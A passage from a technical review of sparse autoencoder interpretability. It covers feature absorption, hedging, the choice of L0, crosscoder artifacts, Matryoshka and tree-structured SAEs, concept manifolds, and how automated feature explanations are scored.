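which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, while the reconstruction stays exact throughout. Every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which the penalty ignores the length of the decoder direction. The cost then falls from 2 to 1, so the incentive is stronger.

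They also trained SAEs on artificial data with four features in perpendicular directions. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one, but still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, showed the same pattern on a slightly larger example, because leaving the general feature inactive frees a slot that the SAE can use elsewhere.

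Absorption can be partial. When the strength of the general underlying feature varied slightly from token to token, its SAE feature still fired alongside the specific one, but at 0.22 instead of 1. The general SAE feature stopped firing only when the underlying strength fell to about 0.75. This complicates the case for using a threshold to remove weak activations, since a cutoff of 0.3 would have deleted correct activations here.

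### Absorption in Gemma Scope

One Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has 16,000 features and an L0 of 59. In it, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seems to mean "starts with S". It has an F1 score of 0.81 and fires on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short". A second feature, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, fires instead.

Two findings suggest that the model does represent the first letter of "short". A linear probe on the activation vector classifies the token correctly, and the model can use the information. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma a prompt asking for the first letter of the word and switched off one SAE feature at a time. Switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the right answer far more than switching off any other feature. When they first removed only the part of the "short" feature that lay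 along the probe's "starts with S" direction, switching the feature off had no significant effect. The "short" feature's cosine similarity with the probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of the S feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the S direction as the S feature does elsewhere.

They turned this into a measurement with four steps:

1. Use k-sparse probes to find all the features that together track a letter, so that an ordinary split doesn't count as absorption.
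2. Find the tokens where all of these features are silent but a linear probe still identifies the letter.
3. For each such token, estimate how much every active feature contributes to the model's answer.
4. Count an absorption if one feature's contribution clearly exceeds all others and its direction partly matches the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens that the linear probe gets right. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope with about 16,000 or 65,000 features. The rate rose with dictionary width and with sparsity, varied widely between letters and showed no obvious trend across layers. Absorption also appeared in their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

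The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it misses partial absorption and cases where two features share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has already copied the letter to the position where it will produce its answer.

Spelling may be an unusually favourable setting for absorption, because the word "short" always starts with S, whereas most concepts in a conversation are only loosely nested. In the artificial data, when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, absorption was milder, and the general feature fired at 0.67 instead of not firing at all. The spelling rates are therefore not a sound estimate for concepts like deception. Absorption is still a concern for anyone monitoring such a concept, because the general feature is most likely to miss cases common enough to have their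 own specific feature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, warn against taking an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent.

Absorption would also make edits unreliable. Chanin and colleagues switched off the feature for a token's true first letter and switched on the feature for another letter, to see whether Gemma would give the wrong answer. With the best dictionaries, the edits often succeeded on average, but they changed Gemma's answer completely for some tokens and not at all for others.

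### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that using a narrower dictionary to reduce absorption introduces a different fault. When a dictionary has too few features for the concepts in the data, each feature mixes in parts of related concepts that have no feature of their own.

A dictionary with a single feature can reconstruct activations better if that feature blends two concepts. Suppose 30% of tokens have the activation vector (1, 0) because only a general concept is present, 10% have (1, 1) because a more specific concept is present too, and the rest have (0, 0). A readable feature would point along (1, 0). It would reconstruct the first group perfectly and have a squared error of 1 on the second, for an average of 0.1 over all tokens. If the feature instead leans about 17 degrees towards the specific concept, the error rises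 to 0.08 on the first group but falls to 0.45 on the second, which lowers the average to 0.07.

The reconstruction term causes this blending, and a stronger sparsity penalty does not fix it, because in this case the blended feature fires on exactly the same tokens as a feature for one concept alone. If two concepts merely tend to occur together, a strong enough penalty can remove the blend, because blending makes the feature fire on extra tokens. If they tend not to occur together, the feature picks up a negative component of the other concept, which the penalty doesn't discourage either.

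To look for hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, added 64 new features, and continued training both the extended and original versions. If the old features contained parts of concepts that lacked their own feature, training with the new features should remove those parts from the old ones. They measured how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones, and subtracted the overlap expected with random directions. They used decoder directions because absorption changes the general feature's encoder but not its decoder.

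In sparse autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far worse at 4,096 features and below. It fell as the dictionaries grew, but did not reach zero at any width. In a separate test, a single feature added to a dictionary of 8,192 responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the largest share of this new direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly for such links.

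They expect hedging to be normal in language-model SAEs, since even very wide dictionaries lack features for many concepts. That is plausible for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, which miss most concepts below a certain frequency. But the measurements only go up to 65,536 features and models of about 2 billion parameters. Hedging decreases as dictionaries get wider, which suggests that it matters less with millions of features. Absorption increases with width, so it is probably the bigger worry there.

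### Choosing the wrong L0

Even a wide enough dictionary can blend concepts if it activates too few features at a time. Suppose the SAE has a feature for each concept in the last example but can use only one per token. On (1, 1), where both concepts are present, it must leave one out unless the active feature carries some of each, so blending again gives a lower loss.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this with artificial data whose true features they knew. In the smallest case, five underlying features were each present 40% of the time, so two were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five, but an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 blended them, even though it started from the correct solution. Concepts that tended to occur together were mixed into each other's features, while concepts that tended to occur apart were mixed in with a negative sign. Most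 subjects rarely appear together in language, so these negative mixtures could be widespread. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a feature for French poetry that includes a meaningless negative component for Harry Potter.

A larger version had 50 underlying features, with an average of 11 active. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, but its features were badly blended. An SAE built by hand from the 50 correct directions and limited to the same L0 had a higher error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, which in this case would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

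Too high an L0 also produces blended features, but too low an L0 does more harm. At an L0 of 18, many features were still correct, whereas at 5 every feature was affected. Starting training at 20 and lowering it to 11 still led to the correct features, but starting at 2 and raising it to 11 did not, because the blended solution is hard to leave once the SAE has reached it. A high L0 can still be harmful. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another artificial test, with 128 underlying features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 but only 23.4% at k = 50.

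For a real model, nobody knows the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect sign. If many features contain pieces of the same concepts, their decoder directions should resemble one another, so they average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of directions:

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{F}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) \rvert$$

On the artificial data, the similarity was lowest at the true L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the similarity rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200, and sparse probes on more than 100 classification tasks also performed best around 200. An L0 below 100 is very common on Neuronpedia, and the recommended range for Gemma Scope 2 is 30 to 60. If they are right, most SAEs in use are too sparse.

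The evidence for a target of 200 is mixed. On Gemma 2 2B, *A is for Absorption* found the cleanest first-letter features at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also differed by letter, and for a rare letter like z it was the lowest available, so different concepts may need different settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reach a similar conclusion from a dictionary with an L0 of 750, where some features seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each feature, did better than BatchTopK at such high L0s.

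Their similarity measure can't pinpoint the best L0 either. For Gemma, it was nearly flat over a wide range of values. They recommend it mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, especially ones that are too low.

### When two models share a dictionary

Sparsity can also distort comparisons between models. To study what fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, has added to a model, researchers can use a crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on the base and chat models at once. Each feature has a single activation but two decoder directions, one for each model. If the base direction has a length of almost zero, the feature contributes only to the chat model, but this does not by itself show that fine-tuning created the concept.

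Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that an L1 penalty can produce such features when both models represent the concept. The penalty on feature $j$ is

$$f_j\left(\lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{chat}} \rVert\right)$$

and it misleads in two ways. The first, which they call complete shrinkage, is the usual shrinkage of an L1 penalty taken to its limit. If a concept has only a weak presence in the base model, the penalty can reduce the base direction to zero while merely shortening the chat direction. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model although the concept was merely weaker in the base model.

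In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate features for each model. If a concept has strength 1 in both models, one shared feature with two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that fire on the same tokens incur a penalty of 1 each, which is also 2, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature.

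To test for both problems, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only feature, find the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations, and divide the base model's multiple by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature belongs to the chat model alone, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They compute the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. A high ratio in the missed part means the feature is affected by shrinkage. A high ratio in the reconstructed part suggests that other features already represent the concept in the base model.

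They trained crosscoders on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed the test. Many had ratios as high as those of features labelled as shared by the two models, and some pointed in exactly the same direction as a base-only feature. Crosscoders trained independently by another group showed similar effects.

The correction is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which removes the direct pressure to shorten a decoder direction. A pair of duplicate features also now uses two slots, while a shared feature uses one. At the same L0 of 100, the new crosscoder found fewer features that appeared chat-only, but more that passed the test. These included features for false information, personal questions and several reasons for refusing a request. Minder and colleagues also found that the features the BatchTopK crosscoder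 marked as chat-only helped to close the gap between the two models' predictions. In the L1 crosscoder, this marking was a poor guide to which features would help.

Researchers identified this artefact and largely removed it, though only for one pair of small models. BatchTopK isn't a general fix. In the hedging experiments, BatchTopK SAEs seemed to blend concepts more than L1 SAEs did.

### Matryoshka SAEs

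The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues put the features in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the activation vector alone, then the first few hundred, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of all these partial reconstructions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert^2$$

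where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ uses only the first $m$ features. (An extra term revives dead features.)

In the "short" example, suppose the S feature comes first and the "short" feature second. If the S feature does not fire on "short", the first partial reconstruction is (0, 0) and its squared error is 2. If it fires, the reconstruction is (1, 0) and the error is 1. The hole in the S feature therefore still improves sparsity slightly, but it now increases the error of the first partial reconstruction by 1.

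Bussmann and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs of different sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate feature for that name had taken over. On Gemma 2 2B, their Matryoshka SAEs had much less of this absorption than standard SAEs and did better at sparse probing and at removing a chosen concept. As the dictionary grew, the Matryoshka SAEs often held steady or improved on such tasks, while other designs got worse.

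The costs they report are slightly worse reconstruction and somewhat longer training. *Feature Hedging* identifies a less visible cost. The first level of a Matryoshka SAE is in effect a very narrow dictionary, and narrow dictionaries hedge. In the example above, shifting the S feature's direction towards "short" would further reduce the first level's error.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso propose that the right weight on the inner levels could make hedging and absorption cancel, because hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general feature's encoder and absorption subtracts some. On artificial data, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect features. On Gemma 2 2B, they used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 features, and gave each level about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one. This beat both the standard SAE and the ordinary Matryoshka SAE on most measures. Higher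 weights did better on one measure of concept removal, though, and they couldn't explain why. They also show that a single weight can't always balance every pair of concepts, so some hedging and absorption remain. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features at different sparsity levels or in different training runs.

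### Orthogonal and tree-structured SAEs

Another idea is to keep decoder directions apart. In the absorbed dictionary above, the "short" feature has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the S feature, so a penalty on similar directions would discourage the merger. The directions in a large dictionary can't all be perpendicular, because there are far more features than dimensions. A penalty is less strict, but if the model's own directions for two related concepts overlap, it pushes the SAE away from them.

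*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses a less rigid method, matching pursuit. In its standard form, matching pursuit picks the feature that best fits the activation vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so features at different levels can separate without the whole dictionary having to be perpendicular. The drawback is that the encoder must pick features one at a time, whereas an ordinary SAE computes all its activations at once. Matching pursuit alone also doesn't rule out absorption. If the dictionary already contains the merged "short" direction, that direction fits (1, 1) perfectly and the search ends after one step.

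*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each feature below the top level has a parent and can fire only when its parent does. If "short" is a child of "starts with S", the "short" feature can't fire on the word "short" unless the S feature fires too.

Cao and colleagues point out that two features can fire together without representing related concepts. Earlier work identified a feature as another's parent mainly by checking whether it was active whenever the other was. By this test, a dense feature that fires on 20% of tokens and has no clear meaning became the parent of many unrelated features. A feature for times and days also became the parent of one for political words like "Republican", because it happened to fire weakly on them. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's decoder direction to point partly towards the child's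 concept, and they train each level to improve on the reconstruction from the levels above it.

At an L0 of 80, a four-level Tree SAE reportedly matched or beat a TopK SAE and a four-level Matryoshka SAE on splitting, absorption and the effect of reconstruction on the model's predictions. It also made fewer errors in pairing parent features with child features, which is less surprising because the training enforces much of what that measure checks.

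The gating makes dead features more likely, because a child feature can't fire if its parent never does. Training therefore has to periodically move dead child features to parents that fire more often. A tree also allows only one parent per feature. A feature for the word "short" could go under "begins with S" or "adjective", but the gate can protect only one of these general features from absorption.

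## When a concept is not a single direction

Matryoshka and tree-structured SAEs still assume that each concept has its own direction, which may be wrong for some concepts. Days of the week run in a cycle, so a model could store them as points on a circle, with the angle giving the day. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved shapes, called manifolds, for colours, years and other concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. An SAE cannot represent a circle or a curve with a single feature, so it usually tiles the shape, covering it with many features that are each active on a small stretch.

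### Covering a circle

Suppose a model stores one variable, an angle, as a point on a circle of radius 1. An SAE has $n$ decoder directions spaced evenly around the circle and may use one feature per point. For a point at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest direction, the best activation is $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. The average over the whole circle is

$$E(n) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

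| | 6 features | 24 features |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch per feature | 60° | 15° |
| Average squared error | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Explained variance | 91.3% | 99.4% |
| L0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity of neighbouring directions | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Underlying variables | 1 | 1 |

The wider dictionary has about a fifteenth of the error, but the model still has only one variable. This resembles feature splitting, in which a punctuation feature splits into features for commas and full stops, except that a circle has no natural places to divide it.

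Four features pointing right, left, up and down could reconstruct every point on a circle exactly, but most points would need two of them at once. More directions also lower the L1 penalty, because the active directions lie closer to the point. If the two nearest features reconstruct each point exactly, the average penalty is 1.27 with four directions, 1.10 with six and 1.01 with 24. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1 SAEs on a circle and likewise found that the loss kept falling slightly until the SAE had dozens of features.

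### Days of the week

A two-dimensional shape might just be two one-dimensional features side by side. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multidimensional feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible because they vary independently, and a set of dog breeds might be reducible because its parts are never active together. A circle is irreducible because the horizontal position limits the vertical position to two values, and both are nonzero at almost every point.

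Engels and colleagues looked for such shapes by grouping SAE features with similar decoder directions and reconstructing activation vectors from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, three groups formed circles, one each for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on a combined score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B had circles for weekdays and months. Few other groups were interpretable, and the researchers don't know whether the method missed some or there are few to find.

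They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside that plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation vector from a prompt about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane found through SAE features put the new answer ahead by 2.01 in the model's raw scores, against 2.58 for a plane fitted with labelled examples. The SAE plane still worked at layer 6, where the plane fitted at layer 8 did not. GPT-2 also has the weekday circle but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so having the circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

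It is also unclear whether the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's activation towards Sunday, as if the angle tracked time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days lay 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours.

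Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model represents the days of the week as seven separate states arranged in a circle. When they moved activations around the circle at layer 2, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. These results complicate the interpretation of an experiment by Bhalla and colleagues, who moved activations between days at layer 19 of the same model and took the smooth change in output as evidence that the shape matters. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays may be an unusually discrete concept, and that low sensitivity has not yet been proven to indicate a separate state.

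If they are right, seven features, one per day, would describe the weekdays well rather than fragment them. Their strength might also matter. When a prompt was evenly split between two days, the activation moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre, mostly without moving between the days. A weakly active weekday feature could therefore reflect uncertainty in the model, one of the explanations Anthropic considered for its Golden Gate Bridge feature.

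### Counting characters

Anthropic found a clearer case of tiling in character counts, which have many more possible values than days of the week. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute how many characters have appeared since the last break.

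The average activation vectors for values of this count from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve rather than lying along a single direction, even though a linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. Six dimensions account for 95% of the variance in these vectors. A single direction would make nearby counts hard to distinguish, while 150 perpendicular directions would use too many dimensions.

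A crosscoder that spans several of the model's layers has a dictionary of 10 million features, ten of which cover the curve. One fires at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. Two features are usually active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. A reconstruction from these ten features follows the curve closely, with small kinks near the features' directions.

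Interventions support the claim that the model uses this curve. Removing the curve's six dimensions had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the values in those dimensions with their averages for a different count changed where the model broke the line. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, have since looked for the same representation in open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

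### Does extra width go to shapes or to rare concepts?

Ten features out of 10 million is a small price for a useful variable. The worry is that some shapes absorb far more. Michaud and colleagues model training as a problem of sharing out $N$ features. If concept $i$ appears on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, and $n_i$ features reduce its loss to $L_i(n_i)$, the best allocation minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

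A sparse autoencoder needs only one feature for a concept that is simply present or absent, so extra width goes to rarer concepts. When a concept is represented as a curved shape, however, the loss may keep falling as more features cover the shape. A hundredth feature on a common shape could then reduce the loss more than the first feature on a rare concept.

To see when this happens, they assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on each shape falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows only as

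$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as wide would cover only 5.4 times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a shape, an SAE with 100 million features covered 3 million concepts when β was much smaller than α.

Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on the shapes that concepts form in the model's activations. On artificial hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the loss fell slowly as features were added, and the higher-dimensional spheres could absorb at least 10,000 features. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling after about two features per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distances more realistic, since a concept can be present at different strengths. They call this probably the strongest argument against the worry.

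The likely explanation is the encoder. A ReLU feature responds to everything on one side of a straight boundary. On a circle of fixed radius, that boundary can cut off a short arc. If points lie at many radii, a boundary that isolates a short arc at radius 2 misses every point at radius 0.5. But a TopK SAE keeps only the most active features for each input, so the feature closest in angle can be active at any radius. Michaud and colleagues reported this test for ReLU and JumpReLU, so the result may be less reassuring for TopK dictionaries such as the one for GPT-4.

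Their evidence from language models is thin. They estimated α from how often features fire in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. With features ranked by frequency, the firing rate fell as rank to the power −0.74 in a dictionary of 16,000 features and −0.57 in one of 32,000. They suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the power in their formula is −(1 + α), so these exponents would make α negative and the outcome harmless. Absorption and tiling also distort firing rates, so neither estimate of α is secure.

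Heavy tiling should produce many decoder directions that are almost identical. Michaud and colleagues looked for these at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found few. In one dictionary of about 262,000 features, every feature with a neighbour above a cosine similarity of 0.97 had a dead neighbour. This makes it unlikely that thousands of features tile one small shape. The test could still miss moderate tiling, since 24 directions evenly spaced around a circle have neighbours just below 0.97.

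The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries also look fairly healthy in this respect. Their coverage of rare concepts kept pace with the number of live features, but it should have lagged behind if shapes had taken up most of the extra width.

### One shape, many dictionaries

Rotating all six directions in the circle example by 30° leaves the error, L0 and explained variance unchanged, but each new direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.87 with the closest old one. If the model uses every angle equally, neither dictionary describes it better, so the boundaries between features are artefacts even though the circle itself comes from the model.

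Bhalla and colleagues use this argument to explain why SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, since several dictionaries may be equally valid descriptions of one shape. They compared SAEs of different designs on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the individual directions agreed poorly, but the features' joint activity gave very similar maps of a given shape. A retrained SAE might also recover the same subspace with different features.

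This can't be assumed to explain every unstable feature, because nobody knows what share of them belong to shapes. Some sets of features are also better than others. Twenty-four features reconstruct a circle better than six, and for a concept with seven separate states, a set with one feature per state would be better.

An SAE could avoid the ambiguity between tiles if a small, fixed group of features spanned the whole shape and fired together everywhere on it, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. They tested for capture at layer 19, using five SAE designs with 32,768 or 65,536 features. For each shape, they selected features one at a time and measured how much of the shape the selected features explained. The share explained kept rising well after the number of selected features passed the number of dimensions the shape occupies, so the SAEs had not captured the shape compactly.

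Several partly redundant features often fired on the same part of a concept, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. For calendar years, some features fired on years with the same last digit, while others responded to the decade. Looking at one of these features alone would give little idea of the timeline they form together.

### Finding the features that belong together

Engels and colleagues grouped features by the similarity of their decoder directions. This works best when the features that together capture a shape point in similar directions. If 24 directions are evenly spaced around a circle, each has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with its nearest neighbours, and a chain of neighbours links the whole circle. With six directions, the similarity between neighbours is only 0.50, so a strict cutoff would miss these links. Features that capture a shape may even be perpendicular.

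Bhalla and colleagues look at which features fire together instead. They use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often the feature fires overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures the link between features $i$ and $j$ after allowing for all the others. Two features with a positive link tend to fire together, while a strongly negative link means one tends to exclude the other, as neighbouring tiles might when only one can be active. The method treats both kinds of link as signs of a shared shape.

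On artificial data with 48 known shapes, the Ising links recovered the groups well at intermediate sparsity. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues hand-selected three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure of joint firing separated the three groups most cleanly, while cosine similarity failed, but nine features is a small test. They also searched a 32,768-feature BatchTopK dictionary without labels and recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. Another group seemed to track uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text.

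Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of search a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the links between features less clear. Fitting a link for every pair of features would also be impractical in a very large dictionary. A dictionary of 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs, but one of 34 million has over 560 trillion. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that methods built around subspaces or manifolds change the unit of analysis, and that their value depends on whether the new unit captures the distinction under study.

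### Working with tiles

Tiling can still give researchers a usable description. Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten character-count features and the curve as two views of the same object. They first tried to study line-breaking without the features, but made little progress because they were training probes for the wrong quantities. They learned from the features to look for the position in the line, the line width and the number of characters left.

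The curve made the calculation easier to follow. To detect the end of a line, parts of the model rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a chosen offset. Describing the same step with features involves many separate interactions, a burden that Gurnee and colleagues call a complexity tax. However, replacing the features with a curve takes a lot of research time and works best for variables whose values researchers can list in advance, which is much easier for a character count than for a concept like deception.

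Tiles are easier to use when a reader can see that they form a set. A label written for one tile may hide this, and Sinii and Balagansky found position features whose automated descriptions failed. Editing one tile can also be misleading. In the circle example, adding 2 units along the direction at 0° to a point at 60° moves the point to 2.6 units from the centre, far outside the region that the model normally uses, rather than around the circle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering a model with a single feature is often unreliable.

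## What automated explanations measure and miss

Nobody can read through millions of features, so researchers have language models write the labels. Many published labels come with an automated interpretability score, which measures how well the label predicts where the feature fires. This is narrower than a measure of how well people understand the feature.

### From activations to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a procedure with four steps:

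1. Run the model under study over a large sample of text (10 million tokens in their case) and record where each feature fires.
2. Show another model, the explainer, passages where one feature fires, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description. They used Llama 3.1 70B and 40 passages of 32 tokens.
3. Give the description, without the activations, to a scorer model and ask it which of a new set of passages activate the feature.
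4. Compare these predictions with the feature's real activations.

In simulation, the oldest scoring method, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature activates at every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper alternatives. In detection, the scorer decides only whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. Detection costs about $588 per 100,000 features with Llama 70B as the scorer, so scoring a dictionary of 34 million features would cost about $200,000. When people rated 81 of the descriptions, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

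If the explainer sees only the passages with the strongest activations in step 2, it writes a concise description that fits them well but misses many weaker activations. Using passages from the whole range improves coverage but can make the description too broad to be useful. If the test in step 3 also relies on the strongest activations, as many do, the score doesn't reflect the weaker activations that the description misses.

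The choice of text also affects which features get a description and a score, because a feature that never fires gets neither. About 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B never fired on the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, but only 1% never fired on text closer to the SAE's training data. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in scores to choices in the procedure, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

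### Balanced tests and rare features

A typical test of an explanation has equal numbers of active and inactive passages. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses up to 50 passages where the feature fires and 50 random ones where it doesn't. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used benchmark, has only 14 passages per feature, ten of them random, and reports the share that the scorer gets right. A scorer that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time, so a score of 0.7 is very little evidence that an explanation is accurate.

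Suppose a description correctly flags 90% of the passages where a feature fires and wrongly flags 10% of those where it doesn't. On 50 passages of each kind, it would be right 90% of the time. But if the feature fires in only 1 of every 1,000 passages, the results for 100,000 passages would be:

| | Description fits | Description doesn't fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 90 | 10 | 100 |
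| Feature is silent | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |

The description flags 10,080 passages, and the feature fires on 90 of them, or 0.9%. Firing on 1 in 1,000 passages is not unusually rare. The average live feature in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary fires less than once in 39,000 tokens, so it would fire on fewer than 1 in 1,000 passages of 32 tokens.

A perfect result on 50 random passages is still statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, the feature would be active on less than 2% of the passages the description flags. Raising that share to half would require a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, which takes thousands of inactive passages to verify. A smaller test can use harder passages instead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds as many as 50 passages on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction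 fires.

How much the false alarms matter depends on how people use the feature. An auditor who sees the feature fire and looks up its description needs to know its specificity, the share of firings that the description fits. The top row of the table puts this at 90 out of 100. Templeton and colleagues tested specificity with a rubric for four Sonnet features. An auditor who relies on the feature to find every passage on a subject needs to know its sensitivity, the share of those passages on which it fires. The first column puts this at 90 out of 10,080.

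A high score is good evidence of specificity if the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones. It shows that the passages where the feature fires have something in common, that a short description can convey it, and that the pattern holds on passages the explainer was not given. Lamsiyah and colleagues class this as moderate evidence for a description, stronger than a label based on a few selected examples but weaker than a test with hard negatives that also tells the feature apart from similar ones. A high score does not show that the model uses the feature, and features from randomly initialised networks can also score well.

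### Features that miss their own concept

When a feature doesn't activate on text that fits its description, the description may be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that Neuronpedia described as responding to web development instructions. Texts written to match that description never activated the feature, because it responds to the Dart programming language. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. Both examples come from a paper promoting a different way of writing descriptions, so they don't show how common such errors are.

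Alternatively, the description may be accurate and the feature may miss cases. To separate the two possibilities, Tian, Tian and Hu dropped the description in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

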